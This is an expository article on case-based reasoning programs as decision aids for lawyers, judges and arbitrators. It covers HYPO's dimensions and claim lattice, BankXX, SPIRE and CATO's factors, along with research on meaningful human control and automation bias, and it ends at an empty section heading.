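# Case-Based Reasoning Tools as Decision Aids for Lawyers, Judges and Arbitrators

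## What these tools do, and what it means for a person to stay in control

Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by comparing it with recorded past cases. Doctors and engineers use it too, but the practice is most formal in law, because lawyers and judges in many countries have to give earlier decisions as reasons for new ones. Since the 1980s researchers have written programs that do part of this work. HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed for American trade secret law, is the model for much of the later work, and language models now do similar tasks for lawyers, judges and arbitrators. These programs are decision aids, which means they supply material for a decision that a person makes and is accountable for. How much of the decision that person controls in practice depends on what the program supplies and how the person uses it.

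### Arguing from precedent

A precedent is an earlier decision that someone cites as a reason for deciding a new case the same way. Courts in the Anglo-American tradition follow the principle of *stare decisis*, which requires them to decide similar cases similarly. Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006), in *Case-based reasoning and law*, point out that the principle contains no test of similarity, and that whether two cases look alike can depend on the result one wants.

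Suppose a customer slips on a spill in a shop and sues the owner. There are two precedents. In one, the spill had been there for an hour, nobody had put out a warning sign, and the customer won. In the other, the spill was a minute old, a sign was already up, and the customer lost. In the current case, the one still to be decided, the spill had been there for forty minutes and there was a sign.

The customer's lawyer cites the one-hour case because the owner there also had plenty of time to clean up. The owner's lawyer distinguishes it, which means she shows that it differs from the current case in a legally relevant way, by pointing out that the shop had no sign. She cites the one-minute case, where there was a sign and the customer lost. The customer's lawyer distinguishes that case because the spill had been there for one minute, not forty. Neither lawyer is mistaken, since both precedents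 are on point, meaning that they share legally relevant features with the current case. But each also differs from it in a feature that helps the other side. Someone still has to decide whether a sign excuses an owner who leaves a spill on the floor for forty minutes, and the precedents don't settle that. A lawyer who found a precedent with both an old spill and a sign would have a considerable advantage. It would be more on point than either of these cases, because it would share with the current case everything that each of them does and more.

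Precedent has less formal force in countries whose law rests mainly on codes, such as France and Germany, though lawyers there also cite earlier decisions. Arbitrators' decisions generally do not bind later arbitrators.

### The lawyer, the judge and the arbitrator

A lawyer argues one side and may concentrate on the precedents that help her client, provided she does not mislead the court. She can expect an opponent to look for the rest. A judge has to hear both sides, decide, and usually give reasons, and a party who thinks the judge got the law wrong can often appeal. An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whom the parties choose, directly or through an institution, to settle their dispute instead of a court. Parties who choose arbitration give up most of their right to appeal. A court can usually annul an arbitrator's decision, called an award, for reasons such as an unfair procedure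 or an arbitrator exceeding the powers the parties gave, but in most countries it will not annul an award merely because the arbitrator misread a precedent.

The damage done by a fault in a tool can therefore depend on who is using it. Suppose a search misses the shop case with the old spill and the sign. If a lawyer ran the search, her opponent may well find the case. If a judge ran it, she can check the results against both lawyers' submissions, and an appeal court can correct her mistake. An arbitrator has submissions to check too, but if the submissions also omit the case, the award will probably stand.

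Judges and arbitrators also have a duty, which lawyers do not, to decide cases personally. A lawyer can give her research to a junior colleague or a machine, so long as she takes responsibility for what she files. If a judge or arbitrator delegates the judging to another person or a machine, the losing party may have grounds to complain even if the result was right.

### Four kinds of output

At a minimum, a tool returns a list of retrieved cases. For the shop dispute, the list would contain the two precedents, perhaps ranked by how closely they match, and the user would read them and decide how to use them. A tool that produces arguments for both sides goes further, showing how the customer could use the one-hour case, how the owner could distinguish it and what the customer could reply. A tool that suggests an outcome, as a recommendation or a probability that the customer will win, also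 proposes an answer to the question that the precedents left open. A drafted decision provides the most, since it already contains the facts, reasons and result and lacks only a signature. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator produces such drafts for a human arbitrator to review.

Engineers had terms for such differences before language models existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work shared by people and machines into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. At each stage, a machine can do none, some or all of the work. Retrieving cases is mostly acquisition, although ranking them by relevance is analysis. Generating arguments for both sides is also analysis, while suggesting an outcome is part of selecting a decision.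 Producing a draft covers selecting the decision and most of the work of carrying it out.

The paper also has a ten-step scale for decisions, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts on its own and ignores the human. A single recommendation is at step four, and a recommendation that takes effect once a person approves it is at step five. A suggested outcome and a drafted decision are therefore one step apart on the scale. The difference may be greater in legal work, because a judge has to give reasons as well as an outcome. A judge who writes her own reasons sometimes discovers that she cannot justify the result she had in mind, which she may never discover if she starts from finished reasons.

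Many recent tools rest on language models, which generate text from patterns in a very large body of earlier text. A model working alone can fabricate a convincing citation to a case or text that does not exist. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages in a collection of documents, such as a database of judgments, and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then generates its answer from the question and the passages. The user can open and read the documents. Errors remain possible because the search may miss the case that matters and the model may misdescribe a case that the search found.

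### Meaningful control

A person has meaningful control over a decision if she can check the tool's output, could decide otherwise without undue burden, and in practice does so when there is reason to. A legal power to reject the output is not enough, because a judge with that power still has little control if checking a draft takes a day and she has forty to sign by Friday.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave it a philosophical basis, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. The paper sets two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts, so that its behaviour would change if these were different.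 Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand both what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for its effects. A person whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on is not in control, even though she is present.

On this account, a designer or a legislator may have control instead of the person using the machine. That suits a self-driving car better than a court, where a particular person has the duty to decide. When the tests are applied to judging, they have to concern that person.

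The emphasis on what people do in practice owes more to Ben Green, a critic of rules that rely on human oversight. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, which an agency can get around by giving a person a nominal role. Fourteen stress human discretion. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines it precisely, but Green finds three elements in them: the person must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

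Green objects that the evidence gives little reason to expect any of this to work. In most high-stakes settings people can already override a tool, and they tend to do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. Even people who do not simply defer to an algorithm give more weight to whatever it highlights, often without noticing. He also argues that oversight rules do harm by making flawed tools look safe and by shifting blame from the officials who adopted the tools to the employees who use them. He would instead require agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that evidence supports the oversight they propose.

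Public confidence is no substitute for such evidence. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 people evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants saw machine decisions as less fair than human ones. Overall, this gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, even if the review was minimal, though among Black liberals it only narrowed. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal review makes a bad process look legitimate.

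Green's argument is weaker against some legal tools than against others. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as the chance that a defendant will commit another offence, and he argues that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one. A precedent is easier to evaluate, because a lawyer can read it and see whether it supports the point, usually in less time than it would have taken to find it. Green himself says that tools which support a decision without recommending one are worth testing. A tool's output is harder to check when it is only a probability that the customer will win, because the reader has nothing to look up. Reading the cases on a list also won't reveal a relevant case that the tool left out.

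### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. A lawyer makes an error of commission when she relies on a tool's inaccurate summary and cites a case for a point it does not support. She makes an error of omission when she misses a precedent because it was not in the search results.

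The effect can be very large, even among experts. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The product was simulated, so the figures do not apply directly to clinics, let alone courts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their actions.

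It may matter whether the person forms a view before seeing the advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases. The witness statements in each case pointed to one verdict, and a supposed AI system gave an assessment that was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. About half the participants gave their own judgment first; the others saw the assessment first. In the third case, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong advice.

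Most of that gain then disappeared. When the people who had judged first saw the advice and had to confirm or modify it, only 43% ended up with the right answer, which was not reliably better than the 34% in the other group at the same step. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment outright, while 58 gave the right answer and 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. Counting only the acceptances would therefore understate the influence of the advice. Judging first also had a drawback. When the system was right, 63% of those who saw its assessment first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who did not. The participants were mostly laypeople, and each saw only one wrong assessment.

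Professionals do not always follow a tool's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on criminal risk scores, most of it American, and found that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions and that judges often override them. In Catalonia, by contrast, officials rarely disagree with RisCanvi, a program that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. According to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, they disagree 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners the program rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

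Neither rate shows who is in control. The Catalan officials may agree with the ratings because they looked at the files and reached the same view, and a judge who overrides often may be rejecting good advice. To tell who is in control, we would need to compare what people do when the advice is right with what they do when it is wrong, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found limited evidence of that sort.

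### What to ask about a tool

To tell whether a lawyer, judge or arbitrator stays in control, we need to know what the tool outputs, from a list of cases to a finished draft, and whether the person or the program forms a view first. We also need to know whether the person can check the output with the documents and time available on an ordinary working day, and whether people depart from the output, especially when it is wrong. The last question is usually the hardest to answer, because someone must have recorded both the tool's advice and the person's decision, and must have an independent way of telling which was right.

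## HYPO: finding trade secret precedents and arguing both sides

HYPO takes a description of a trade secret dispute, finds similar precedents, and outlines the arguments each side could make from them. Rissland and Ashley developed it at the University of Massachusetts, where Ashley, a former Wall Street lawyer, was Rissland's doctoral student. The 1990 version, which Ashley described in a book, had 33 cases and compared cases on 13 scales, called dimensions. In *HYPO'S Legacy*, a thirty-year retrospective, Bench-Capon regards HYPO as the most influential project in artificial intelligence and law.

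A trade secret is information that is valuable to a business and that the business has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. An owner who sues (the plaintiff) must show that a rival (the defendant) misappropriated the secret, for example by bribing an employee or by using information it knew to be confidential. The defendant usually answers that it got the information legitimately or developed it independently. Courts have no definition precise enough to settle such disputes by logic alone. No rule sets, for instance, how many people a company can tell before the information stops being secret. Lawyers therefore argue from decided cases, and Rissland and Ashley designed HYPO to do the same.

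### Dimensions

HYPO compares trade secret cases on dimensions. Each dimension is a scale for one legally relevant aspect of a case, running from strongest for one side to strongest for the other. HYPO can therefore compare cases that have little in common on the surface, such as one about a rivet machine and one about a computer manual.

The dimension for disclosures to outsiders has three main parts. The prerequisites are the facts a case must include for the dimension to apply: two companies compete, the plaintiff has confidential information about a product, and it has disclosed that information to some outsiders. The focal slot is the fact that places a case on the scale, here the number of outsiders told. The range gives the possible values, from zero to ten million. A further entry records that a lower number helps the plaintiff.

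HYPO's dimension for security measures has eight steps, from minimal precautions to nondisclosure agreements with employees. Few of the other dimensions are as finely graded. Bench-Capon (2023), in *Whatever Happened to Hypotheticals?*, counts ten of the thirteen as really yes-or-no facts. The dimension for restricted disclosures, for example, could record any percentage of outsiders who promised to keep the secret, but HYPO uses only 0% and 100%.

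*Modelling Legal Argument*, Ashley's (1988) doctoral dissertation, explains where the dimensions came from. Legal treatises and law review articles often collect in one footnote the cases that depend on a particular feature, some won by plaintiffs and some by defendants. Ashley turned such groupings into dimensions. He writes that a lawyer would recognise the comparison, though probably not the word "dimension".

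A dimension can also be a near miss, with some but not all of its prerequisites present. The dissertation's definition is narrower, since the only thing missing must be the fact that would place the case on the scale. For example, if a company told outsiders about its product but nobody promised to keep the information confidential, the dimension for restricted disclosures is a near miss. Near misses point to facts that would change the argument if true.

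### The claim lattice

After HYPO works out which dimensions apply to the current case, it retrieves every precedent that shares at least one of them or has a dimension that is a near miss in the current case. It arranges these precedents in a claim lattice, a branching diagram with the current case at its root. The more a precedent shares with the current case, the closer it is to the root.

HYPO orders precedents by set inclusion, not by the number of dimensions they share with the current case. One precedent is more on point than another only if it shares with the current case every dimension that the other shares, and at least one more. Let C be the set of dimensions that apply to the current case, and P and Q the sets that apply to two precedents. The precedent with set P is more on point than the one with set Q when Q ∩ C is a proper subset of P ∩ C.

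Counting shared dimensions would often give a different answer. In one of Ashley's examples, the precedent *Amoco* shares three dimensions with the current case and the precedent *Analogic* shares two. One of *Analogic*'s two is not among *Amoco*'s three, so neither case is more on point, and they go on separate branches. Ashley writes that ranking them would be comparing apples and oranges. The plaintiff won one case and the defendant won the other, so a program that picked the higher count would have decided the question the lawyers would be arguing about.

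Giving each dimension a weight would not solve the problem either. A feature that matters more than another in most disputes may matter less when a third feature is present, or when one of them is extreme. Ashley also objects that programs which score matches discard the lower-scoring precedents. In law, the precedent with the second-highest score may be the one the other side cites. Bench-Capon adds that statistics would have been impractical because fitting a line between the plaintiffs' wins and the defendants' wins would have required hundreds or thousands of cases, and HYPO had 33.

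To find the best precedents for each side, the program starts at the root and goes down each branch until it reaches a citable case. A case is good for a side to open with if that side won it and it shares with the current case at least one dimension that favours that side. In the dissertation, nine dimensions favour the plaintiff and four, including telling outsiders, favour the defendant. A plaintiff who has told outsiders gains little by opening with a case in which another plaintiff told outsiders and won anyway, because the two cases share only a weakness. But the case is a good reply if the defendant claims that telling outsiders is fatal, so HYPO saves it for that.

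### Crown Industries v. Kawneer

*Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) works through an example that takes its facts from a real case. Between 1962 and 1964, Crown Industries developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic door openers. It sold the packs to five shops, which installed them, and told a third party about them. A Crown employee also told the company Kawneer about them in 1963 and 1965. Kawneer brought out a competing product after six years of development, and Crown sued. In 1971, a federal court in Illinois decided for Kawneer.

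HYPO analysed the facts as if the dispute were new. In the 1987 version only one dimension applied, the one for disclosures to outsiders. Three others were near misses, among them the dimension for restricted disclosures, because none of the people Crown told had agreed to keep the information secret. These are the cases that matter most in the argument:

| Case | Outsiders told | Did they promise secrecy? | Winner |
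|---|---|---|---|
| *Crown* (the current case) | 5 or 7 | No | To be argued |
| *Midland-Ross v. Sunbeam* | 100 | No | Defendant |
| *Midland-Ross v. Yokana* | 100 | No | Defendant |
| *Data General* | 6,000 | Yes | Plaintiff |

The paper's text gives five disclosures for Crown, but the figure showing the argument gives seven. The dissertation also records seven, which fits five shops, the third party and Kawneer. For *Midland-Ross v. Sunbeam*, the dissertation gives 97 disclosures and the paper gives 100. Neither discrepancy affects the argument, because Crown told far fewer people than any of the other plaintiffs whether the number was five or seven.

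HYPO then generates a three-ply argument, in which one side cites a precedent, the other responds, and the first rebuts. Kawneer, the defendant, goes first because only it has a most-on-point case in this version of the lattice. It argues that it should win because Crown disclosed information to outsiders, as did the plaintiffs in both *Midland-Ross* cases, who lost.

Crown's response first distinguishes *Midland-Ross v. Sunbeam*, because the plaintiff there told 100 outsiders and Crown told only seven. It then cites *Data General*, where the plaintiff told 6,000 people and still won. Crown can argue that if 6,000 disclosures did not defeat that claim, seven should not defeat this one.

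In rebuttal, Kawneer distinguishes *Data General* by pointing out that the people who learned Data General's secrets had agreed to keep them, unlike the people Crown told.

HYPO has three ways to distinguish a precedent, and the exchange uses two of them. In its first answer, Crown compares the two cases on a dimension they share, the number of outsiders told. Kawneer's rebuttal uses a dimension that applies to the precedent but not to the current case. The third way, which the dissertation calls trumping, is to cite a more on-point case decided for the other side, but Crown cannot do that on the actual facts.

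*Data General* would be more on point than either *Midland-Ross* case if the dimension for restricted disclosures applied, so HYPO generates a hypothetical in which everyone Crown told had promised secrecy. *Data General* then shares two dimensions with the current case, while the *Midland-Ross* cases share only one of them. When HYPO runs the argument again, Crown trumps Kawneer's point with *Data General*, arguing that it should win because the plaintiff in that case also told outsiders who had agreed to keep the secret, a feature the *Midland-Ross* cases lack. Ashley and Rissland describe this as a big shift in the balance towards the plaintiff.

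The shift is smaller in the dissertation, where Ashley ran the same example with more dimensions. One added dimension covers secrets that a plaintiff discloses to the defendant during negotiations, which Crown had also done. Kawneer can therefore cite two further precedents, *Speedry* and *Automated Systems*, and *Data General* trumps neither of them. With this dimension added, and no change in the case law, the program reports after the same hypothetical that both sides can make a strong argument.

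In the longer run, HYPO's entry for Crown's response to *Speedry* is "None." A note underneath lists evidence that would help Crown's lawyer, namely that Crown took security measures and that Kawneer saved time or money by using Crown's information. With those facts she could cite *Space Aero*, in which the plaintiff had also revealed its secrets in negotiations but won. HYPO only outlines the argument, so the lawyer still has to find out whether the facts are true and explain to a judge why they should matter.

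### Hypotheticals

The name HYPO comes from "hypotheticals", the invented cases that law professors and judges use to test an argument. Rissland had studied how United States Supreme Court judges use them when questioning lawyers. *Hypotheticals as Heuristic Device* (Rissland and Ashley, 1986) gives an example from a dispute over a school official's search of a girl's handbag for cigarettes. A judge asked whether a male teacher could pat down a sixteen-year-old girl to find them. The state's lawyer replied that the constitutional limit on searches did not apply to school administrators. The judge then asked whether they could carry out strip searches.

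HYPO can make such cases in five ways. It can supply the missing fact in a near miss, as in the Crown example. It can make a case stronger or weaker on a dimension that already applies, or move the case to the extreme of that dimension. It can switch to a related dimension, such as from how many people were told the secret to whether they promised to keep it. And it can change a case step by step until it resembles a chosen precedent.

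Rissland and Ashley show how the methods combine, using an invented dispute between two companies, Widget-King and Cupcake. Suppose Widget-King told its secret to 100 outsiders, as in *Midland-Ross*. Then suppose the outsiders all signed nondisclosure agreements, as in *Data General*, and that there were 6,000 of them, or even ten million. The program can generate that last case because ten million is the top of the range. A lawyer has to recognize that a secret told to ten million people is not a secret, even if all of them promise to keep quiet, because the program has no such knowledge, as Rissland and Ashley point out. The next hypothetical raises a different doubt, which is whether the agreements would be enforceable if the signers got nothing in return.

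An early version of HYPO produced one useful hypothetical by accident, when it changed a plaintiff's secret from unique technical knowledge about computer hardware to knowledge about bank accounting practices. *Automated Systems* was a precedent against protecting information about customers' business operations, so the change should have made the plaintiff's position much weaker. But the lawyer using the program saw at once that the precedent was distinguishable, because the knowledge in the new case was still unique and still gave its owner a large advantage over competitors. That suggested an argument for protecting business knowledge of this kind, which the program had not been searching for. Rissland and Ashley then added methods for producing such cases deliberately.

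Later programs largely dropped hypotheticals. Bench-Capon traces the change to factors, the simpler features used in HYPO's successor, CATO. A factor is either present in a case or absent, and it always favours the same side. Hypotheticals can test where a dimension stops helping one party and starts helping the other, but with factors, the person who codes the case decides this before the program runs. An analyst who records that Crown "disclosed its secrets to outsiders" has decided that seven people are enough to count against it, and the lawyer who uses the program may never notice that decision.

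### Does HYPO pick a winner?

HYPO does not give a verdict because, as Ashley and Rissland argue, case-based reasoning is inherently adversarial. There is seldom one right answer, only arguments from past cases that may conflict, so they say the recommendations of such a program "always must be viewed as presenting alternatives." When two precedents with opposite outcomes are on different branches of the lattice, HYPO has no rule for choosing between them and gives the lawyer both.

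Yet the same paper uses the lattice to compare the strength of the two sides. In the original Crown case, the defendant has most-on-point precedents and the plaintiff has none, which Ashley and Rissland take as a sign that the defendant has a strong argument. In the dissertation, this comparison is part of the output, and the summary above the arguments for Crown includes the statement "DEFENDANT can make a stronger argument". Ashley also lists "deciding the problem situation accordingly" among the steps of the reasoning process, although he writes that law has no right answers, only competing interpretations.

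The way HYPO makes the comparison helps reconcile the two positions. A point counts if the other side has no case that is more on point to trump it. When only one side has such points, the program reports that this side has the stronger argument. When both have them, it reports that both can make a strong argument, however many points each has. The result describes the precedents in the program's collection and does not estimate the chance that a judge will agree. A defendant could have the "stronger argument" because of a single precedent that any judge would find unpersuasive.

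Ashley gives the example of *Amoco Production Co. v. Lindley*, in which an employee had developed a computer program for analysing data from oil wells and his employer claimed it as a trade secret. HYPO reported that the employer had the stronger argument, and the precedents it listed included *Structural Dynamics*, in which employees had signed a broad nondisclosure agreement. The court decided for the employee, relying on the distinction that Lindley's agreement was less comprehensive. HYPO had also generated this distinction, but under its rules only a more on-point case, not a distinction, cancels a point. Ashley says that the court gave the distinction more weight than HYPO did. He also notes that the court sent the trade secret claim back to the trial court without finally deciding it, so the example does not clearly show that HYPO was wrong.

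Ashley then ran a nearly identical dispute under invented names, with the real *Amoco* decision added as a precedent. That one case changed HYPO's assessment, and the program now reported strong arguments on both sides.

Even so, saying that the defendant has the stronger argument comes close to suggesting an outcome. HYPO's assessment is easier to check than a bare probability because HYPO prints the precedents and the replies to them underneath, and a lawyer who reads the *Amoco* output will find the argument that succeeded. The order is less helpful, because the lawyer sees the assessment before the arguments. In Agudo and colleagues' Spanish experiment on guilt judgments, people who saw a wrong assessment first did worse than people who formed their own view first. It is unknown whether lawyers would react to HYPO's summary in the same way.

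### Coding the cases and testing the results

For every case in HYPO, someone has to read the court's opinion and enter the facts by hand, using a set of linked forms about the companies, their products, their employees, the secret information and who learned it. The user has to enter the current case in the same way, from menus. HYPO then took 199 seconds to produce the full set of arguments for Crown on a Texas Instruments Explorer, which needed about 20 minutes to load the program.

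A fact that neither the forms nor the dimensions cover has no effect on the argument. According to Ashley's summary of the Crown opinion, Kawneer developed its product independently of what Crown had disclosed, and Crown's power pack had no unique features that were not already generally known in the field. Both facts help Kawneer, and a lawyer would probably want to use them. But none of the thirteen dimensions covers independent development or information that competitors already have, so neither fact appears in the arguments that HYPO prints. The lawyer's control over the result therefore depends partly on her remembering facts that the program cannot represent.

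HYPO's small collection is another limit. Ashley compared the program's results with *USM Corp. v. Marson Fastener Corp.*, a 1979 decision about a machine for making rivets. Ten of the cases that the court cited or distinguished were in the collection, and HYPO identified nine of them as important. The court also discussed 31 cases on the trade secret claim that were not in the collection, so HYPO had only about a quarter of the cases the court used. A lawyer who relied on HYPO alone would have been exposed to the error of omission, because she could not have learned from its output that the other 31 cases existed.

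HYPO takes its citations from records that a person has entered, so it can't invent one as a language model can. But users can store hypotheticals alongside real cases. In the USM comparison, one of the nine cases HYPO selected as best for the plaintiff was a hypothetical.

The program also covers only trade secret law and a few contract claims that often accompany trade secret disputes. Extending it to another field would mean writing new dimensions and coding new cases.

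Ashley tested HYPO by comparing its output with the opinions in four real cases and with the footnotes of a treatise on trade secrets. In *Crown*, HYPO's output included *Midland-Ross v. Sunbeam* among the defendant's best cases, and the court had cited it too. In *USM*, HYPO's output and the court's decision both favoured the plaintiff. These matches are encouraging, but some agreement was to be expected, because the dimensions came from legal writing that groups the cases in much the same way. The excerpts Ashley compiled from three of the treatise's footnotes list *Crown*, *Midland-Ross* and *Speedry* as authorities for the same proposition, with *Data General* as a contrast.

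None of these comparisons involved a lawyer using HYPO for a client. Ashley planned an experiment in which lawyers and law students would receive the facts of a dispute and the same precedents as HYPO, choose cases to cite, and outline the arguments. Legal experts would then rank the results without knowing which came from the program. The dissertation describes this only as a plan, and there seems to be no published test of practising lawyers using HYPO. The experiment would have measured only whether HYPO argues as well as people do. To learn whether the lawyer or the program is in control, researchers would have to watch lawyers use it and see whether they notice a missing precedent or reject a weak argument.

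### BankXX and SPIRE: looking beyond a small collection

Ashley had already suggested connecting HYPO to LEXIS and WESTLAW, the large commercial databases of judgments. A keyword search there could return a thousand cases, and HYPO could in principle have picked out the best, but a person or program would first have had to translate all thousand opinions into HYPO's forms. Rissland stayed at Massachusetts and worked with other students on two programs that approached retrieval in different ways.

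BankXX, which she developed with David Skalak and Timur Friedman, deals with personal bankruptcy under Chapter 13 of the American bankruptcy code. It stores legal theories and cases in a network, where the same case can appear as a set of facts, as a position on various dimensions, as a bundle of citations to other cases, and as an example of a typical story. The program starts at one point and repeatedly follows the link that looks most promising, a technique called best-first search. It gathers material for an argument as it goes, much as a lawyer doing research follows citations from one judgment to the next.

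The scoring rules determine what counts as promising. Rissland and colleagues explain that the aim was a balanced collection, including legal theories and cases for and against the user's side. If BankXX has already found plenty of cases for one side, another adds little to the score, and the search turns to other kinds of material. This helps a lawyer who might otherwise stop once she had enough support for her own position, but it works only if the scoring rules reflect what a good argument requires.

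Rissland's group tested several versions of BankXX and judged the results from several perspectives. Bench-Capon calls the study one of the most detailed evaluations in artificial intelligence and law, if not the most detailed. His review does not give the scores, so a lawyer cannot learn from it how much relevant material to expect BankXX to miss. The study had little influence. By March 2017 Google Scholar listed 19 citations of it, and Bench-Capon could not name any later program clearly based on BankXX.

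SPIRE, by Rissland and Jody Daniels, applied HYPO's method of analysis to a small set of hand-coded cases and used the results to search a much larger database of uncoded judgments. The user describes a new case, and the program builds a claim lattice from the hand-coded cases. It then gives INQUERY, an ordinary text search engine, the full texts of the cases in the top two layers as examples of what to look for. INQUERY returns judgments from the database with similar wording.

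Long judgments are slow to read, so a second stage searches each one for relevant passages. SPIRE bases these searches on short excerpts that people have collected from earlier judgments on a particular question, such as whether a debtor was sincere. Daniels and Rissland tried several ways of turning the excerpts into searches. Using all the words in the excerpts, including repetitions, worked better than using each different word once. Searching for passages where words from an excerpt occurred together also did well.

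The search step in retrieval-augmented generation is similar, except that it gives the passages to a language model, while SPIRE shows them to a person. SPIRE made more cases available than HYPO could, but did less of the analysis. The judgments INQUERY finds have no dimensions attached, so the program cannot place them in the lattice or generate a three-ply argument from them. The lawyer has to read the passages and work out which side each case helps and how the other side would distinguish it.

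## CATO and issue-based prediction: from teaching distinctions to predicting winners

Ashley moved to the University of Pittsburgh in 1989, where he and his doctoral student Vincent Aleven developed CATO, a program that teaches law students to argue from precedents. CATO covers trade secret law, as HYPO does, but describes cases more simply. Ashley and another student, Stefanie Brüninghaus, later used the same descriptions, and almost the same data, in a program that predicts which side will win instead of giving the user arguments to assess.

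### From dimensions to factors

CATO replaces HYPO's dimensions with factors, which are typical patterns of facts that are either present in a case or absent. It has 26 factors, numbered F1 to F27 with no F9. Half favour the plaintiff and half the defendant. For example, F4 (the defendant agreed not to disclose the information) and F6 (the plaintiff took security measures) favour the plaintiff, while F10 (the plaintiff disclosed its secrets to outsiders) favours the defendant.

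The full collection has 148 cases, compared with HYPO's 33. An analyst reads each court opinion and decides which factors apply. The program then works from the list of factors, not from the facts.

The new list also includes independent development (F17) and information that competitors already know (F20), the two points in Kawneer's favour that HYPO could not represent. Several other new factors concern how the defendant got the information, for example by deception or by reverse engineering (analysing a product to work out how it was made).

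### Which differences are distinctions

A difference between two cases is useful to a lawyer only if it helps her client. *Teaching with Dialectic Arguments vs. Didactic Explanations* (Desai and Ashley, 2002) reports that law professors find students often miss this. Students can spot factual differences, but they may cite one that strengthens the other side.

One of CATO's exercises concerns Tony Mason, who invented a cocktail called Lynchburg Lemonade. He took some care to protect the recipe, and only his bar served the drink. He revealed the recipe in negotiations with a sales agent for the Jack Daniel's distillery, who knew it was secret. The distillery then marketed the cocktail without paying him. Anyone who analysed the drink could have worked out the recipe. Mason's lawyer cites *Boeing v. Sierracin*, which the plaintiff won, and the student has to distinguish it on behalf of the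 distillery.

| Factor | Favours | In Mason's case? | In *Boeing*? | Useful to the distillery as a distinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 Disclosure in negotiations | Defendant | Yes | Yes | No, shared |
| F6 Security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes | No, shared |
| F21 Defendant knew information was confidential | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes | No, shared |
| F4 Agreed not to disclose | Plaintiff | No | Yes | Yes |
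| F12 Disclosures to outsiders restricted | Plaintiff | No | Yes | Yes |
| F14 Restricted materials used | Plaintiff | No | Yes | Yes |
| F16 Information reverse-engineerable | Defendant | Yes | No | Yes |
| F10 Secrets disclosed to outsiders | Defendant | No | Yes | No, helps Mason |
| F15 Unique product | Plaintiff | Yes | No | No, helps Mason |
| F18 Identical products | Plaintiff | Yes | No | No, helps Mason |

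When the plaintiff won the precedent, the defendant can distinguish it by citing a plaintiff's factor found only in the precedent or a defendant's factor found only in the current case. Either one makes the new plaintiff's position weaker than the earlier plaintiff's. The other differences make it stronger. For example, Boeing won even though it had told outsiders, so Mason is better off on that point because he had told none. If the defendant won the precedent, the plaintiff can distinguish it by the same test with the sides reversed.

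When a student cites F15 and F18 for the distillery, CATO responds on Mason's behalf that Boeing won without these strengths, so Mason has an even stronger case for winning.

### The factor hierarchy

Some distinctions matter more than others. To show why a factor matters, CATO links the 26 factors to 11 broader conclusions, called abstract factors, and links those to five legal issues, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret. A factor can count for or against the conclusion it is linked to. For example, a promise of confidentiality supports the conclusion that there was a confidentiality agreement, and a later waiver by the plaintiff cancels that support.

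A lawyer can use the hierarchy to downplay a distinction by finding another factor that supports the same conclusion. The distillery might argue that, unlike the defendant in *Boeing*, it did not use restricted materials (F14). Mason's lawyer can reply that the restricted materials mattered because they showed that the defendant knew the information was confidential, and that the distillery's agent also knew Mason's information was confidential (F21). *Lessons From Implementing Factors with Magnitude*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson's later reworking of CATO's analysis, places both factors under the same conclusion.

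F12 is an even weaker distinction, because Mason had not told any outsiders and so had nobody to restrict. The comparison of factors still lists it as a point for the distillery, since Boeing had restricted what outsiders could do with its information and Mason had not. The tutorial includes it in the model answer. Bench-Capon and Atkinson treat F12 as an exception to F10, because restrictions offset the harm that disclosure would otherwise do to the plaintiff's claim. A student who only compares the lists, without knowing why F12 counts as a factor, cannot see this.

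If no other factor supports the same conclusion, the opponent can emphasise the distinction instead. Suppose a defendant won the earlier case because it had developed the information itself (F17). The current defendant did not, but can show that competitors knew the information (F20). F20 cannot replace F17, because F20 concerns whether the information was a secret, while F17 concerns whether the defendant misappropriated it.

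CATO adds downplaying and emphasising to HYPO's argument moves. Neither gives the user a final answer. For example, when a defendant has used both deception and reverse engineering, the hierarchy shows that the two factors conflict over whether the defendant used questionable means, but there may be no general rule for deciding which prevails.

### CATO in the classroom

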